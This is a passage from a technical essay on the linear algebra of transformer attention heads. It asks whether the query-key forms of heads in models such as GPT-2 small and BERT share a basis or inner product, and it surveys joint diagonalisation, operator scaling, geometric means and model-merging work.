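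To see why, suppose one head's matrix has diagonal entries a and b on the two axes and off-diagonal entry c. Rotating the axes by θ changes c to c cos 2θ − ½(a − b) sin 2θ and leaves the sum of all the other squared off-diagonal entries unchanged. Summing the square of this new entry over all heads gives a quadratic form in (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), so the angle that minimises this sum comes from an eigenvector of a two-by-two matrix. In GPT-2 small, one pass through all pairs of axes takes 294,528 rotations.

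A Jacobi method uses rotations, which preserve the dot product, so it can only find bases that are orthonormal under M = I. The first three heads in the example share a basis exactly, but it isn't orthogonal under the dot product, and the best rotation lowers the sum of squares by only 70%. A poor fit therefore doesn't rule out a shared basis. In an RMSNorm model with the gains folded in, the method can still test the narrower claim that the heads share a basis that is orthogonal under the normaliser's inner product.

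Signal-processing researchers often get around this restriction by whitening the data with a covariance matrix and then rotating. Whitening requires a positive definite matrix, and a covariance matrix is positive definite when no direction has zero variance. The symmetric part of an attention head isn't positive definite, so the heads' own forms can't be used for whitening.

### Dropping the restriction to rotations

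Ziehe and colleagues' algorithm, FFDIAG, minimises the same sum over all invertible matrices V. The sum is also zero at V = 0. To avoid that solution, the algorithm multiplies V at each step by I + W, where W has a zero diagonal and is small enough to keep I + W invertible. It treats W and the remaining off-diagonal entries as small, so it can find W by solving a separate two-by-two linear system for each pair of axes. In Ziehe and colleagues' test without orthogonality or positive definiteness, an iteration took 0.034 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds for AC-DC, a rival method.

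Their test matrices had at most about 50 rows, far fewer than the 768 in GPT-2 small. *Least-Squares Joint Diagonalization of a matrix set by a congruence transformation* (2009) also found that FFDIAG did worse than two competitors in simulations with high noise and a non-orthogonal basis. It attributed this to occasional failures when the true basis is ill-conditioned, meaning that some of its axes are nearly linear combinations of the others.

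With attention heads, joint diagonalisation can fail in another way, derived here. Suppose an activation v has a score of zero with itself in every head, and all the rows of V move close to v. Every entry of every V S_h V^T then approaches zero, so the off-diagonal error does too, even though V is almost singular. Requiring the rows to have unit length doesn't prevent this. Such a v exists for any eleven heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, because their 704 query readouts leave at least 64 dimensions of activations whose queries are all zero. The off-diagonal error is therefore informative only alongside the size of the diagonal entries and the condition number of V.

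Pham's criterion rules out this collapse by using determinants. Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2018), in *Beyond Pham's algorithm for joint diagonalization*, write it, up to a constant factor, as the sum over matrices C_h of

log det diag(V C_h V^T) − log det(V C_h V^T),

where diag keeps only the diagonal entries. For positive definite matrices, the sum is zero when every V C_h V^T is diagonal and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit if rows of fixed length crowd together. Rescaling the rows of V doesn't change it, so the ambiguity in the lengths of the axes shows up directly as flat directions of the objective. Ablin and colleagues minimise it about ten times faster than Pham's original algorithm on sets of 100 matrices with 40 rows, including one set from brain recordings.

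But the logarithms require positive definite matrices, and none of the heads in O'Desky's survey has a positive definite symmetric part. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity to each S_h would make it positive definite, but it would also reintroduce the dot product, which the identity represents, and push the search towards bases that are orthogonal under it.

### Two random mixtures

He and Kressner avoid a search by forming two random weighted sums of the matrices and solving the two-matrix problem for those. If all the matrices share a basis, then with probability 1 the basis that diagonalises the two sums also diagonalises every matrix. If the matrices differ by an error of size ε from a set that shares a basis, the remaining off-diagonal error is, with high probability, at most proportional to ε. This second guarantee requires some weighted sum of the matrices to be invertible.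 They suggest using the result as the starting point for an optimisation method, since they know of no such method that is guaranteed to reach the best solution by itself.

Mixing also deals with the low rank of attention heads. In GPT-2 small, B_h is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, and its symmetric part has rank at most 128. Neither has an inverse, so the two-matrix formula doesn't apply to individual heads. A weighted sum of six or more symmetric parts can have full rank. With fewer than six, every sum is singular, and the analyst first has to remove the activations that all the symmetric parts send to zero.

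However, the eigenvalue ratios of two sums needn't be real, because the symmetric parts have both positive and negative eigenvalues. If some ratios are complex, no real basis diagonalises even these two sums. If a basis were shared exactly, all the ratios would be real, and a small error can make ratios complex only if they were nearly equal. Ratios far from real would therefore be evidence against a shared basis.

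Nearly equal ratios also make the recovered axes unreliable, even when the matrices do share a basis. In an example derived here, S_1 = I and S_2 = diag(1, 1 + g), and noise adds 0.01 to the off-diagonal entries of S_2. This turns the common axes by about 0.6 degrees if g = 1, but by about 32 degrees if g = 0.01. In each case the new axes diagonalise both S_1 and the noisy S_2 exactly, so the remaining error is zero and can't reveal the rotation.

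More heads help if they weight the two axes differently. If the ratio of the two weights is the same in every head, the axes cannot be separated using the forms. FFDIAG's two-by-two system for that pair then has no unique solution, and Ablin and colleagues find that, under the same condition, their approximation to Pham's criterion has an additional flat direction.

The following table compares the methods for H heads. Ziehe et al. and Ablin et al. report that the number of operations per iteration is proportional to Hd², but applying the step to all the matrices takes about Hd³ operations with ordinary matrix multiplication. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this is about 130 billion multiplications per step, which a single GPU can handle easily.

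| Method | Approximate cost | Requirement | Main difficulty with attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobi rotations | Hd³ per pass | Basis orthonormal under M = I | Assumes the inner product in advance |
| FFDIAG | Hd² to choose a step, Hd³ to apply it | Invertible V | V can become almost singular |
| Pham's criterion | Same as FFDIAG | Positive definite matrices | Heads don't meet the requirement |
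| Two random mixtures | d³ once, plus Hd² for the mixing | An invertible mixture | Ratios can be complex or nearly equal |

### Blocks instead of axes

With only a few heads, proportional weights are unavoidable. In GPT-2 small, the common basis of six generic heads gives each head 128 readouts that have zero weight in the other five, so all 128 have proportional weights. The forms then determine each head's block of readouts but not the axes inside it.

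Joint block diagonalisation looks only for the blocks. Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, model the matrices as A Σ_h A^T, where each Σ_h is zero outside a common set of diagonal blocks, and their matrices don't have to be symmetric. They first find the space that the columns of A span, using a singular value decomposition of all the matrices and their transposes stacked together. They then look for a matrix X that satisfies the linear equations

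B_h X = X^T B_h for every h.

Multiples of the identity always satisfy these equations. If A is square and the heads share blocks, X = A^(-T) Γ A^T also satisfies them, where Γ multiplies each block by its own constant, because Γ commutes with every Σ_h. The eigenspaces of X then identify the blocks. In the two-dimensional example, X = [1 0; −1 0] satisfies the equations for the three heads that share a basis. Adding the head [1 0; 0 −1] leaves only multiples of the identity as solutions.

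The solution determines less of M than a common set of axes does. As Cai and Li point out, any invertible change of basis inside a block gives an equally good solution, so the blocks determine which subspaces are orthogonal but not the lengths or angles within each one.

Solving the linear equations is also computationally demanding. For GPT-2 small, X has 589,824 unknown entries, and storing the full least-squares matrix in double precision would take about 2.8 terabytes, so an analyst would need an iterative method. A common, less demanding procedure is to run ordinary joint diagonalisation and then group the axes into blocks. Cai and Li note that this procedure relies on a conjecture that mathematicians have only partly proved.

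### Asymmetric heads

Using only the symmetric parts discards any difference between a head's score for x against y and its score for y against x. Two-dimensional blocks can keep that difference. If a head's query and key readouts are the coordinates, each product q_i(x) k_i(y) in the score occupies the block [0 1; 0 0]. A common set of two-dimensional blocks would then be a version of the common basis that keeps the antisymmetric parts, but it would leave the inner product inside each block undetermined.

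The two-sided model B_h = F D_h G^T from the previous section also keeps them. Statisticians call this a canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition of the three-dimensional array formed by stacking the heads' matrices. Each component has a query readout, a key readout and one weight per head. Any layer has such a decomposition with Hn components, made up of its stored query and key readouts, so the existence of one doesn't show that the heads have anything in common.

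The model becomes informative when it has fewer than Hn components, but then it generally can't be exact. In GPT-2 small, the forms of a layer's twelve heads sum to the product of the transposed stack of query weights and the stack of key weights. If both stacks have independent rows, this sum has rank 768, but a model with R components can only produce a sum of rank R or less. Evidence for sharing therefore has to come from how quickly the error grows as R falls, and the usual measure of that error, the Frobenius norm, depends on the coordinates.

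Another way to constrain the model is to use the same readouts on both sides, B_h = F R_h F^T, where R_h need not be diagonal or symmetric. DEDICOM, a statistical model of asymmetric relationships, has this form for a single matrix. RESCAL, a model for databases of facts, uses one F for many matrices, each describing a different relation between the same entities.

If F is a d by d matrix, this model also puts no constraint on the heads, because any invertible F works and R_h = F^(-1) B_h F^(-T) is the head in other coordinates. If F has only r columns, with r < d, the model requires all the query and key readouts to lie in one r-dimensional space. This condition doesn't depend on the coordinates, and it is false for any layer with d independent query readouts. Even where it holds, replacing F by FL and R_h by L^(-1) R_h L^(-T) fits equally well for any invertible L, so the model would not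 determine a basis for the shared space or an inner product on it.

### Shared projections in BERT

In 2020, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi applied the two-sided model to trained transformers in *Multi-Head Attention*. They began with BERT-base, a language model with 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer. On average, the individual heads' forms weren't low rank relative to their maximum possible rank of 64. But when they multiplied the heads' concatenated query matrices by their concatenated key matrices, a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the product's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). They took this as evidence that the heads use common projections.

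The product they examined is the sum of the heads' forms, and a sum can be low-rank for other reasons. In an example derived here, one head has the form diag(10, 0) and another has diag(0, 1). Their sum is diag(10, 1), with 99% of its energy in the first dimension, although the two heads use different coordinates. Heads can also cancel. For example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) sum to diag(2, 0). We therefore can't tell from the sum's spectrum whether it reflects shared subspaces, differences in strength or cancellation.

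Their compression experiments are better evidence because they measure how well the models still work after compression. They replaced the heads' separate query and key matrices in each layer with one shared pair and gave each head a list of weights for the shared components. They fitted this CP model to DeiT-B, an image classifier, without retraining it. For BERT-base, they trained the model on each language task, compressed it and trained it again.

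| Shared components per layer | DeiT-B, accuracy on ImageNet | BERT-base, average score on GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7% | 83.0 |
| 768 | 81.8% | 83.2 |
| 512 | 81.6% | |
| 384 | 81.3% | 82.5 |
| 256 | 80.7% | 81.7 |
| 128 | | 77.6 |

DeiT-B lost only 0.4 percentage points with half the components, although nothing in its training encouraged sharing. The BERT scores are harder to interpret because the second round of training may have created some of the sharing. ALBERT, which uses the same attention layer at every depth, was more sensitive. Its average score fell from 85.3 to 77.9 with 384 components. The researchers suspect that reusing a layer forces its heads to use more varied projections.

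Some of the savings may also come from heads being larger than necessary, not from overlap between them. In a three-layer version of DeiT-B trained from scratch, standard heads of half the usual size matched the full-size model's accuracy of 68.1%. At a quarter of the usual size, standard heads reached 67.5% and shared components 68.0%. The advantage of sharing was clearer in English–German translation. When the dimensions were reduced from 512 to 128, the model with shared components matched the full-size standard model's BLEU score of 27.40, while the reduced standard model scored 26.89.

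So sharing components makes better use of a fixed number of dimensions. But *Multi-Head Attention* fits separate readouts for queries and keys, so it doesn't test whether a single inner product works for both.

### Architectures with built-in sharing

Some designs impose sharing before training. *Does Self-Attention Need Separate Weights in Transformers?* (2024) multiplies by one matrix W_s for both queries and keys, then rescales the coordinates with a diagonal matrix, D_q for queries and D_k for keys. In its row-vector notation, the query-key form is W_s D_q D_k W_s^T. This is the common-basis model with F = W_s, so heads that shared W_s but had their own diagonal matrices would fit it exactly. But the form is symmetric, so apart from any treatment of position, the score between two tokens is the same whichever one is the query.

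In grouped-query attention, which Mistral Small uses, several heads share one set of keys. These heads ignore the same key subspace in any coordinates, but as shown in the previous section, their symmetric parts generally can't have a common basis.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 use, makes all the heads in a layer read from compressed vectors. McCormick, in *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*, gives the sizes for DeepSeek-V3, where d is 7,168. One shared projection reduces each activation to 1,536 numbers for the queries, and another reduces it to 512 for the keys and values. Apart from a separate component that carries position, each head's form is

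B_h = C_Q^T R_h C_K,

where C_Q and C_K are the shared projections and R_h is a 1,536 by 512 matrix that belongs to the head. Each layer has 128 heads of dimension 128, or 16,384 key readouts, and all of them lie in a space of at most 512 dimensions. The heads therefore ignore at least 6,656 dimensions of the stream in common when they compute these keys.

This fact holds in any coordinates but doesn't provide an inner product. If the model doesn't normalise the compressed vectors, C_K can absorb any invertible 512 by 512 matrix and the R_h its inverse, as with the freedom in head space.

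It is unclear whether heads would use such a small space without a constraint. DeepSeek-V3 places no similar constraint on its heads' outputs, and McCormick used singular values to check whether they occupy a smaller space anyway. The first 10 to 15 layers had substantially reduced rank, but in about 80% of the layers the rank could be reduced only slightly while keeping 99.9% of the energy. Such thresholds depend on the dot product, and the result concerns outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about queries and keys.

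### Evidence from trained heads

None of the works discussed so far measures how closely the query-key forms of a trained language model fit a common basis. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses heads whose weights can be diagonalised by the same orthogonal matrices, but in a theoretical model and under an explicit condition.

*What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) comes closer by plotting the query-key matrices of BERT-base, many of which have visibly larger entries on the diagonal. If the matrices were nearly diagonal as stored, the stored coordinates would be a common basis. But the plots show only the first 32 rows and columns of each matrix, and a matrix with large diagonal entries can still have a large off-diagonal part. A d × d matrix B of rank n satisfies (tr B)² ≤ n‖B‖², where ‖B‖ is the Frobenius norm. If all d diagonal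 entries are equal, they account for at most n/d of the squared norm. In BERT-base this is one twelfth, so at least eleven twelfths would lie off the diagonal.

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a method called QK diagonalization. They pass a head's query and key vectors through two separate learned encoders, which produce a list of query features and a list of key features. The method is "diagonal" because the i-th query feature interacts only with the i-th key feature, but it doesn't diagonalise B. They add up the scores from these pairs, apply the softmax and train the encoders to reproduce the head's attention pattern, with penalties that keep most features inactive. In a later version they trained on all the heads of a layer together and learned how much each feature contributes to each head. Those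 contributions play the same role as the weights D_h in the CP model, but the features needn't form a basis, because there can be far more of them than dimensions.

The method takes queries and keys as input, so it starts in the coordinates of the head space, but its objective needs no inner product (derived here). If we change the coordinates of the queries and keys, we can adjust the encoders to keep every feature's activation the same. The attention pattern and the penalties depend only on those activations, so the loss also stays the same, unlike a sparse autoencoder's. The outcome could still depend on the coordinates through the optimiser and the initial weights.

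A head with n = 64 is already a sum of 64 products of one query readout and one key readout, so a simpler description has to use far fewer features at a time. Jermyn and colleagues had difficulty doing this with pairs of single features while matching the attention patterns well. Almost every variant relied almost entirely on roughly a thousand induction features. Some were quite specific, such as one for surnames and one for words about spatial directions. Adding more features didn't reduce the error, and in the experiments with several heads, the extra features tended to cancel out.

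They call these results preliminary and say poor training could be the cause. But they suspect that a reasonable number of single-feature pairs may not be enough to reproduce attention patterns, and they have moved on to features with several dimensions on each side. If they are right, a shared structure in attention may consist of blocks rather than individual axes, which would leave even more of the inner product undetermined.

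## Can scaling, averaging or alignment recover the inner product?

Even when joint diagonalisation finds shared axes, it leaves their lengths open. Another approach is to compute a complete M from the heads' weights. The obvious estimate adds up, over all heads,

M = Σ (W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K),

which makes the squared length x^T M x of an activation equal to the total squared length of its queries and keys. A change of coordinates A turns this matrix into A^(-T) M A^(-1), as it should. But the head-space freedom changes it too. For a single head with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (0, 1), the estimate is the identity. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights, which preserves B, turns the estimate into diag(4, 1/4).

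We could remove this ambiguity by always using the pair of weight matrices with the smallest squared norm, which weight decay favours. The estimate is then the sum of (B B^T)^(1/2) + (B^T B)^(1/2), which depends only on the forms. However, the squared norm is defined using the dot product, so the estimate no longer transforms as an inner product should when the coordinates change. The same head has B = [0 1; 0 0] and again gives the identity. Under A = diag(1, 1/3), the form becomes [0 3; 0 0] and the new estimate is diag(3, 3), but converting the identity to the new coordinates gives diag(1, 9).

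### An estimator that respects both freedoms

The following estimator, derived here, avoids both problems. For any candidate M, we can choose coordinates in which M is the identity and add up the squared entries of all the forms there. If M = G^T G, then G is such a change of coordinates, and the total is

f(M) = Σ tr(M^(-1) B M^(-1) B^T).

The estimate is the M with determinant 1 that minimises f. Without the determinant condition, f would have no minimum, because doubling M divides f by four. The head-space freedom does not affect the estimate, because f depends only on the forms. If B and M both change by the rule for A, f stays the same, so the minimiser changes by the same rule, apart from an overall factor when A changes volumes.

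To find the condition at the minimum, let P = M^(-1). A small change dP changes f by tr(dP Σ (B P B^T + B^T P B)), and it preserves the determinant if tr(M dP) = 0. At the minimum, the first trace must be zero whenever the second is, which requires

Σ (B M^(-1) B^T + B^T M^(-1) B) = λM

for some number λ. In coordinates where M is the identity, this means that the heads together respond equally strongly to every direction: the sum of |Bx|² + |B^T x|² over all heads is the same for every unit vector x.

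For example, let B_1 = diag(2, 0) and B_2 = diag(0, 1). If P has diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, then f = 4a² + c², and the determinant condition is ac = 1 + b². Since 4a² + c² ≥ 4ac ≥ 4, the minimum is 4, reached only when b = 0 and c = 2a. This gives P = diag(1/√2, √2), so M = diag(√2, 1/√2). Under the dot product, where P = I, f is 5. In coordinates where M is the identity, the heads become diag(√2, 0) and diag(0, √2), which are equally strong.

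The √2 comes entirely from the difference in strength between the heads. If the first head were diag(200, 0), the estimate would be about diag(14.1, 0.07). Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the heads' terms instead would make each head's strength irrelevant, but every M = diag(m, 1/m) would then be equally good. So the estimator sets the lengths that a common basis leaves open by convention rather than from further evidence in the weights.

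### Why a stationary point is the minimum

Minimising over 768 × 768 matrices might seem likely to get stuck in a local minimum, but f has none that isn't global. Given two candidates with determinant 1, we can choose coordinates in which the first is the identity and the second is diagonal, with entries e^(s_1), …, e^(s_d). The matrices M(t) with entries e^(t s_i) form a path between them. If b_ij are the entries of the forms in these coordinates, f along the path is a sum of terms

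b_ij² e^(−t(s_i + s_j)).

Each term is a convex function of t, so f is convex along the path. If f is stationary at one candidate, no other candidate has a lower value of f.

This is a case of the Kempf–Ness theorem, which concerns a group of matrices acting on a vector. *Invariant theory and scaling algorithms for maximum likelihood estimation* (Améndola, Kohn and colleagues, 2020) states it for groups that are defined by polynomial equations and contain the transpose of each of their members. For such a group, a vector is as short as the group can make it if and only if no small move in the group changes its length to first order. Here the vector is the list of all entries of the forms, and the group consists of the volume-preserving changes of coordinates. *Recent progress on scaling algorithms and applications* (2018) calls this step from a local to a global minimum the amazing part of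 the theorem.

The two-sided version is operator scaling, which *Gradient descent for unbounded convex functions on Hadamard manifolds* (2024) credits to Gurvits. It looks for separate metrics M_1 and M_2 that minimise Σ tr(M_1^(-1) Y M_2^(-1) Y^T) over a list of matrices Y. For attention heads, we can put both B and B^T on the list for every head (derived here), so that swapping M_1 and M_2 doesn't change the objective. Because the objective is convex, the point halfway between (M_1, M_2) and (M_2, M_1) gives a value no higher than either, and the two metrics are equal there. Requiring a single M for queries and keys therefore doesn't raise the minimum, and results about operator scaling apply to the single-metric problem.

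### When there is no minimum

Améndola and colleagues give a test for whether the objective can get arbitrarily close to zero. For attention heads, it can if and only if the forms and their transposes together map some subspace of activations into a space of smaller dimension. A single head with 2n < d always meets this condition, because B and B^T together map the whole stream into at most 2n dimensions.

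The standard form of a head shows why f has no minimum. In GPT-2 small, a head depends on only 128 of its 768 standard coordinates. Let M be diagonal, with entries c on those 128 coordinates and c^(−1/5) on the other 640. Its determinant is 1 and f = 64/c², so f approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it. The same happens with any set of fewer than six heads. A single generic 768 × 768 matrix of full rank would keep f above a positive bound, so the minimum is missing because the heads have low rank.

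For six generic heads, a minimum exists but is not unique. In each head's block of standard coordinates, replacing the query coordinates q by Lq and the key coordinates k by L^(-T) k changes M without changing any form. This leaves 2,080 free parameters per head, or 12,480 in total. A full layer of twelve generic heads has exactly one minimiser. The proof starts with a layer whose stacked query weights and stacked key weights are both orthogonal matrices. For such a layer, M = I satisfies the condition at the minimum, and generically the only changes of coordinates that preserve all twelve forms are I and −I. This makes the layer stable in the sense of invariant theory, and if one layer is stable, all but exceptional layers are.

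In an intermediate case, f has a positive lower limit but never reaches it. For B_1 = [0 1; 1 0] and B_2 = diag(0, 1), the metric M = diag(m, 1/m) gives f = 2 + m². This approaches 2 as m approaches 0 but never equals 2, because M doesn't define an inner product at m = 0.

### How the iteration runs

The condition at the minimum suggests an algorithm that starts with M = I and repeatedly computes the left-hand side of the condition, rescales the result to determinant 1 and uses it as the next M. For two separate metrics, this is the flip-flop algorithm, which statisticians use to estimate covariances. Améndola and colleagues show that it is essentially the same as the standard algorithm for operator scaling. This guarantees that, after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input and the inverse of the allowed error, it either detects that the objective can approach zero or brings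 the matrices close to satisfying the condition. In the intermediate case, M diverges.

With one metric, the iteration can alternate between two matrices. In the example with diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 1), it goes from I to diag(2, 1/2) and back. Together, these two matrices solve the two-sided problem, so by the halfway argument above, their geometric mean, diag(√2, 1/√2), solves the one-sided problem. An analyst should therefore take the geometric mean of the last two matrices. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one step takes about 22 billion multiplications if the program works with W_Q and W_K instead of the full forms.

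The flip-flop algorithm finds the maximum likelihood estimate for a matrix normal model, in which each matrix has independent normal entries after a suitable change of coordinates on each side. The estimator above corresponds to the model with the same change of coordinates on both sides. In coordinates where M is the identity, this model describes the heads as noise with no preferred direction. The fitted M summarises which directions the heads as a whole use strongly. Fitting M doesn't require heads to read from separate subspaces or share axes, so a good fit wouldn't establish either claim.

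### Averaging metrics

If each layer supplies its own M, we may want an average. The arithmetic mean transforms correctly under A, but averaging the metrics and averaging their inverses, which measure the lengths of readouts, give different answers. For I and diag(4, 1/4), the mean is diag(2.5, 0.625), while the inverse of the mean inverse is diag(1.6, 0.4). The geometric mean gives diag(2, 1/2) both ways. For two positive definite matrices it is

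M_1 # M_2 = M_1^(1/2) (M_1^(-1/2) M_2 M_1^(-1/2))^(1/2) M_1^(1/2).

Bonnabel, Collard and Sepulchre (2010), in *Rank-preserving geometric means of positive semi-definite matrices*, describe the geometric mean of two matrices M_1 and M_2 as the midpoint of the shortest path between them. The distance between the matrices is the square root of Σ (log λ_k)², where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of M_1^(-1) M_2. For more than two matrices, the Karcher mean minimises the sum of squared distances to them. It always exists and is unique, but has no known closed form. The distance between two metrics is the same in all coordinates, so it can measure how much the metrics of two layers disagree without requiring a third metric.

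Averaging matrices from individual heads doesn't work, because each head provides only a semidefinite matrix such as W_Q^T W_Q, which gives length zero to every activation that W_Q maps to zero. Bonnabel and colleagues show that if a geometric mean transforms consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, it is almost always zero for two matrices of rank below d/2. The mean's range has to lie in both matrices' ranges, and two subspaces that small generally share only the zero vector.

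The usual remedy is to regularise by adding a small positive definite matrix to each head's matrix before averaging. But the result depends on which matrix is added, however small it is. In an example derived here, adding ε² I to diag(4, 0) and diag(0, 1) gives a geometric mean of approximately diag(2ε, ε). Adding ε² diag(1, 9) instead gives approximately diag(2ε, 3ε), so the second entry is now the larger. As ε shrinks, the ratios of the entries tend to 2:1 in the first case and 2:3 in the second. As with Pham's criterion, adding the identity makes the result depend on the dot product.

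Bonnabel and colleagues propose a different mean that preserves rank by averaging the subspaces separately from the shapes within them. They had to give up invariance under general changes of coordinates and keep it only under rotations and uniform scaling, so this mean also presupposes the dot product. The problem doesn't arise for whole layers, since f has a full-rank minimiser for a generic layer of GPT-2 small.

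### What alignment methods assume

Alignment methods look for a map that makes two sets of vectors match. Orthogonal Procrustes, one such method, cannot show what inner product the two sets share, because it allows only maps that preserve the dot product and so assumes that the dot product is the right metric on both sides. It takes two matrices X and Y with corresponding rows, such as the activations of two models on the same tokens, and finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. If X^T Y has the singular value decomposition U Σ V^T, then R = U V^T.

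Canonical correlation analysis whitens each set of vectors, then computes the best match. It allows any invertible map, but it measures lengths by the sample covariance. If Y = X diag(1, 3), it gives perfect agreement, whereas Procrustes generally gives a mismatch. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a family of partial whitenings that connects the two methods through a single parameter, so choosing that parameter amounts to choosing a metric.

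Within one model, all layers share the same coordinates, so alignment has no arbitrary differences to remove. A rotation that improves the match between two layers' activations describes how the activations change with depth. Between two heads, a rotation can remove part of the freedom in choosing head-space coordinates, but comparing the aligned rows of W_Q still requires a metric on the residual stream.

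Comparing two separately trained models requires some map A between them, because their coordinates are unrelated. One way to test whether they share a geometry would be to fit A without restricting it to rotations and see whether A^T A is close to a multiple of the identity. If it were, the two models' dot products would correspond, which would suggest that training reproduces the same geometry. Procrustes can't provide this evidence because it imposes the correspondence. The test is unreliable in directions where the activations hardly vary, since the data barely constrain A there.

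### Merging transformers

Researchers have used alignment to merge several trained models into one by averaging their weights. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* how the head-space freedom interferes with this averaging. Suppose two models have the same B, but one has its queries multiplied by c and its keys divided by c. Averaging the query weights and the key weights separately gives B multiplied by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. For c = 4, the merged scores are 56% larger than those of either original model.

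Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, reduce this problem by rotating each head of one model towards the corresponding head of the other before averaging. They prove that the best rotation for queries and keys together comes from the SVD of

W_(Q,1) W_(Q,2)^T + W_(K,1) W_(K,2)^T,

with two further terms for the biases. They do the same for values and outputs, and can also rescale the queries and keys by opposite factors, as in the example above. On pairs of image classifiers, this brought the models' weights closer together than methods that only reorder neurons.

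Alignment affected performance unevenly. Zhang and colleagues tested three merging methods on two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, that they had fine-tuned to classify emotions or recognise names. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, alignment changed the score by at most 0.03 points. The largest gain was for DeBERTa on name recognition in an unfamiliar dataset, where alignment raised the score after simple averaging from 10.8 to 23.3. For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy after simple averaging from 7.6% to 10.2%, which is about chance for ten classes. With the best merging method, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 32.5%. Rescaling changed these accuracies by at most 0.04 percentage points.

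None of this is direct evidence about M, because the rotations act only inside each head and are chosen to minimise a distance that already uses the dot product of the stream. A successful merge therefore shows that the two models' heads are similar in their stored coordinates, but not that heads within a model share an inner product.

Maurya and colleagues avoid alignment by merging the forms themselves, then factoring the result into query and key weights. To keep the merged form close to each original, they penalise the difference D between them by ‖Λ^(1/2) D Λ^(1/2)‖². This equals tr(M^(-1) D M^(-1) D^T) with M = Λ^(-1), which is the measure of size used in the estimator above. They set Λ to a multiple of the activations' variances in each coordinate plus a small multiple of the identity, rather than inferring M from the heads. Because they leave out the covariances between coordinates,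 rotating the stream would change the penalty. They report better results than methods that merge the weight matrices separately, which supports merging B directly but doesn't show that their choice of M is better than others.

### Why finding an M proves little

The estimator returns exactly one M for any generic layer, even one with random weights, and that M can look far from random. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, a single step of the iteration on a random layer of GPT-2 small gives a largest eigenvalue more than 30 times the smallest. With all 144 heads, the ratio falls to a little over 2. A wide spread of eigenvalues in an M estimated from one layer may therefore be only sampling noise.

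An M close to the identity isn't evidence of learning either, because a trained model might have kept this property from initialization. Random initial weights favour no direction, so an estimate from enough heads is already close to the identity before training. The first control is therefore to run the same procedure on the model's initial weights.

A more demanding test, derived here, is to fit M on half of the heads and check whether it gives a lower f on the other half than the dot product, M = I. Both matrices have determinant 1, so neither gains an advantage from its overall scale. Suppose the fit gives M = diag(√2, 1/√2), as in the earlier example. For a held-out head diag(2, 1), this M gives a lower f than the dot product (4 compared with 5), but for diag(1, 2) it gives a higher one (8.5 compared with 5).

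The average of f over random heads is symmetric across directions, so it is stationary at M = I, and by the convexity argument, that point is its minimum. Fitting M's 295,295 parameters therefore helps on the heads used for fitting but not on the held-out heads.

The split needs some care:

- Six heads from one layer of GPT-2 small leave 12,480 parameters of M undetermined, so a better split puts 72 of the model's 144 heads in each half.
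- Heads that share keys, as in Mistral Small, must stay in the same half. Otherwise the held-out heads aren't independent of the fitted ones.
- As in any comparison across layers, the gains have to be folded into the weights, so that M = I is the normaliser's inner product.

Even if M does better on the held-out heads, the heads might share only a tendency to weight some coordinates more than others, such as giving little weight to those with outliers. To check this, we can fit a diagonal M and see whether it does as well on the held-out heads. Since f mainly reflects how strongly the heads use each direction, we also need to test whether they read from separate subspaces, by fixing the fitted M and measuring the angles between the held-out heads' readouts under it.

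Random weights also differ from trained ones in ways unrelated to sharing, such as their singular values. A closer control replaces each trained form B with R^T B R, using an independent random rotation R for each head. This preserves the head's singular values and the angles between its own query and key readouts, but removes any orientation it shared with other heads. The average of f over these rotations also has its minimum at M = I. If the fitted M improves on the dot product by more for the real heads than for many of these rotated sets, the heads must share some orientation.

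The remaining control is to train the model again from other random seeds. An analyst can't compare the entries of M directly between runs, because each run may have its own coordinates. But rotating the coordinates changes neither the eigenvalues of M nor the ratio of f under M to f under the dot product on held-out heads, so the analyst can compare those without aligning the models.

Comparing the directions of M between runs does require an alignment, which itself needs a held-out test. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* fitted maps that reorder coordinates and flip their signs between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. On held-out data, the maps for the full stream did worse than predicting each coordinate's average. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had stable matches across sets of prompts. A general rotation might align such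 models better, but it has many more parameters to fit.

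## Can the inner product be taken from activations or from the vocabulary?

An analyst can also compute M from the activations that real text produces, or from the vectors that turn the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, without fitting it to the heads' weights. Both methods give a matrix that changes with the coordinates as an inner product should, but the two matrices generally differ.

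### Weighting a head by the activations it reads

Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations at one layer over some dataset. When x becomes Ax, C becomes A C A^T, so C^(-1) becomes A^(-T) C^(-1) A^(-1), which is how M transforms. Under M = C^(-1), a difference between two activations is long if it lies in directions where the data vary little.

The head's singular values relative to this M are those of C^(1/2) B C^(1/2), where C^(1/2) is the symmetric positive matrix whose square is C. No change of coordinates alters them (derived here). Their squares are the eigenvalues of C B C B^T, which becomes

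(A C A^T)(A^(-T) B A^(-1))(A C A^T)(A^(-T) B^T A^(-1)) = A (C B C B^T) A^(-1),

and this matrix has the same eigenvalues.

The squares also have a concrete meaning. If x and y are independent, with mean zero and covariance C, the variance of their score is

E[(x^T B y)²] = E[tr(x x^T B y y^T B^T)] = tr(C B C B^T),

which is the sum of the squared singular values. Each term of the decomposition therefore accounts for a definite part of the variance. Keeping the k largest terms gives the form of rank k whose scores are closest to the head's own, in mean squared error over such pairs.

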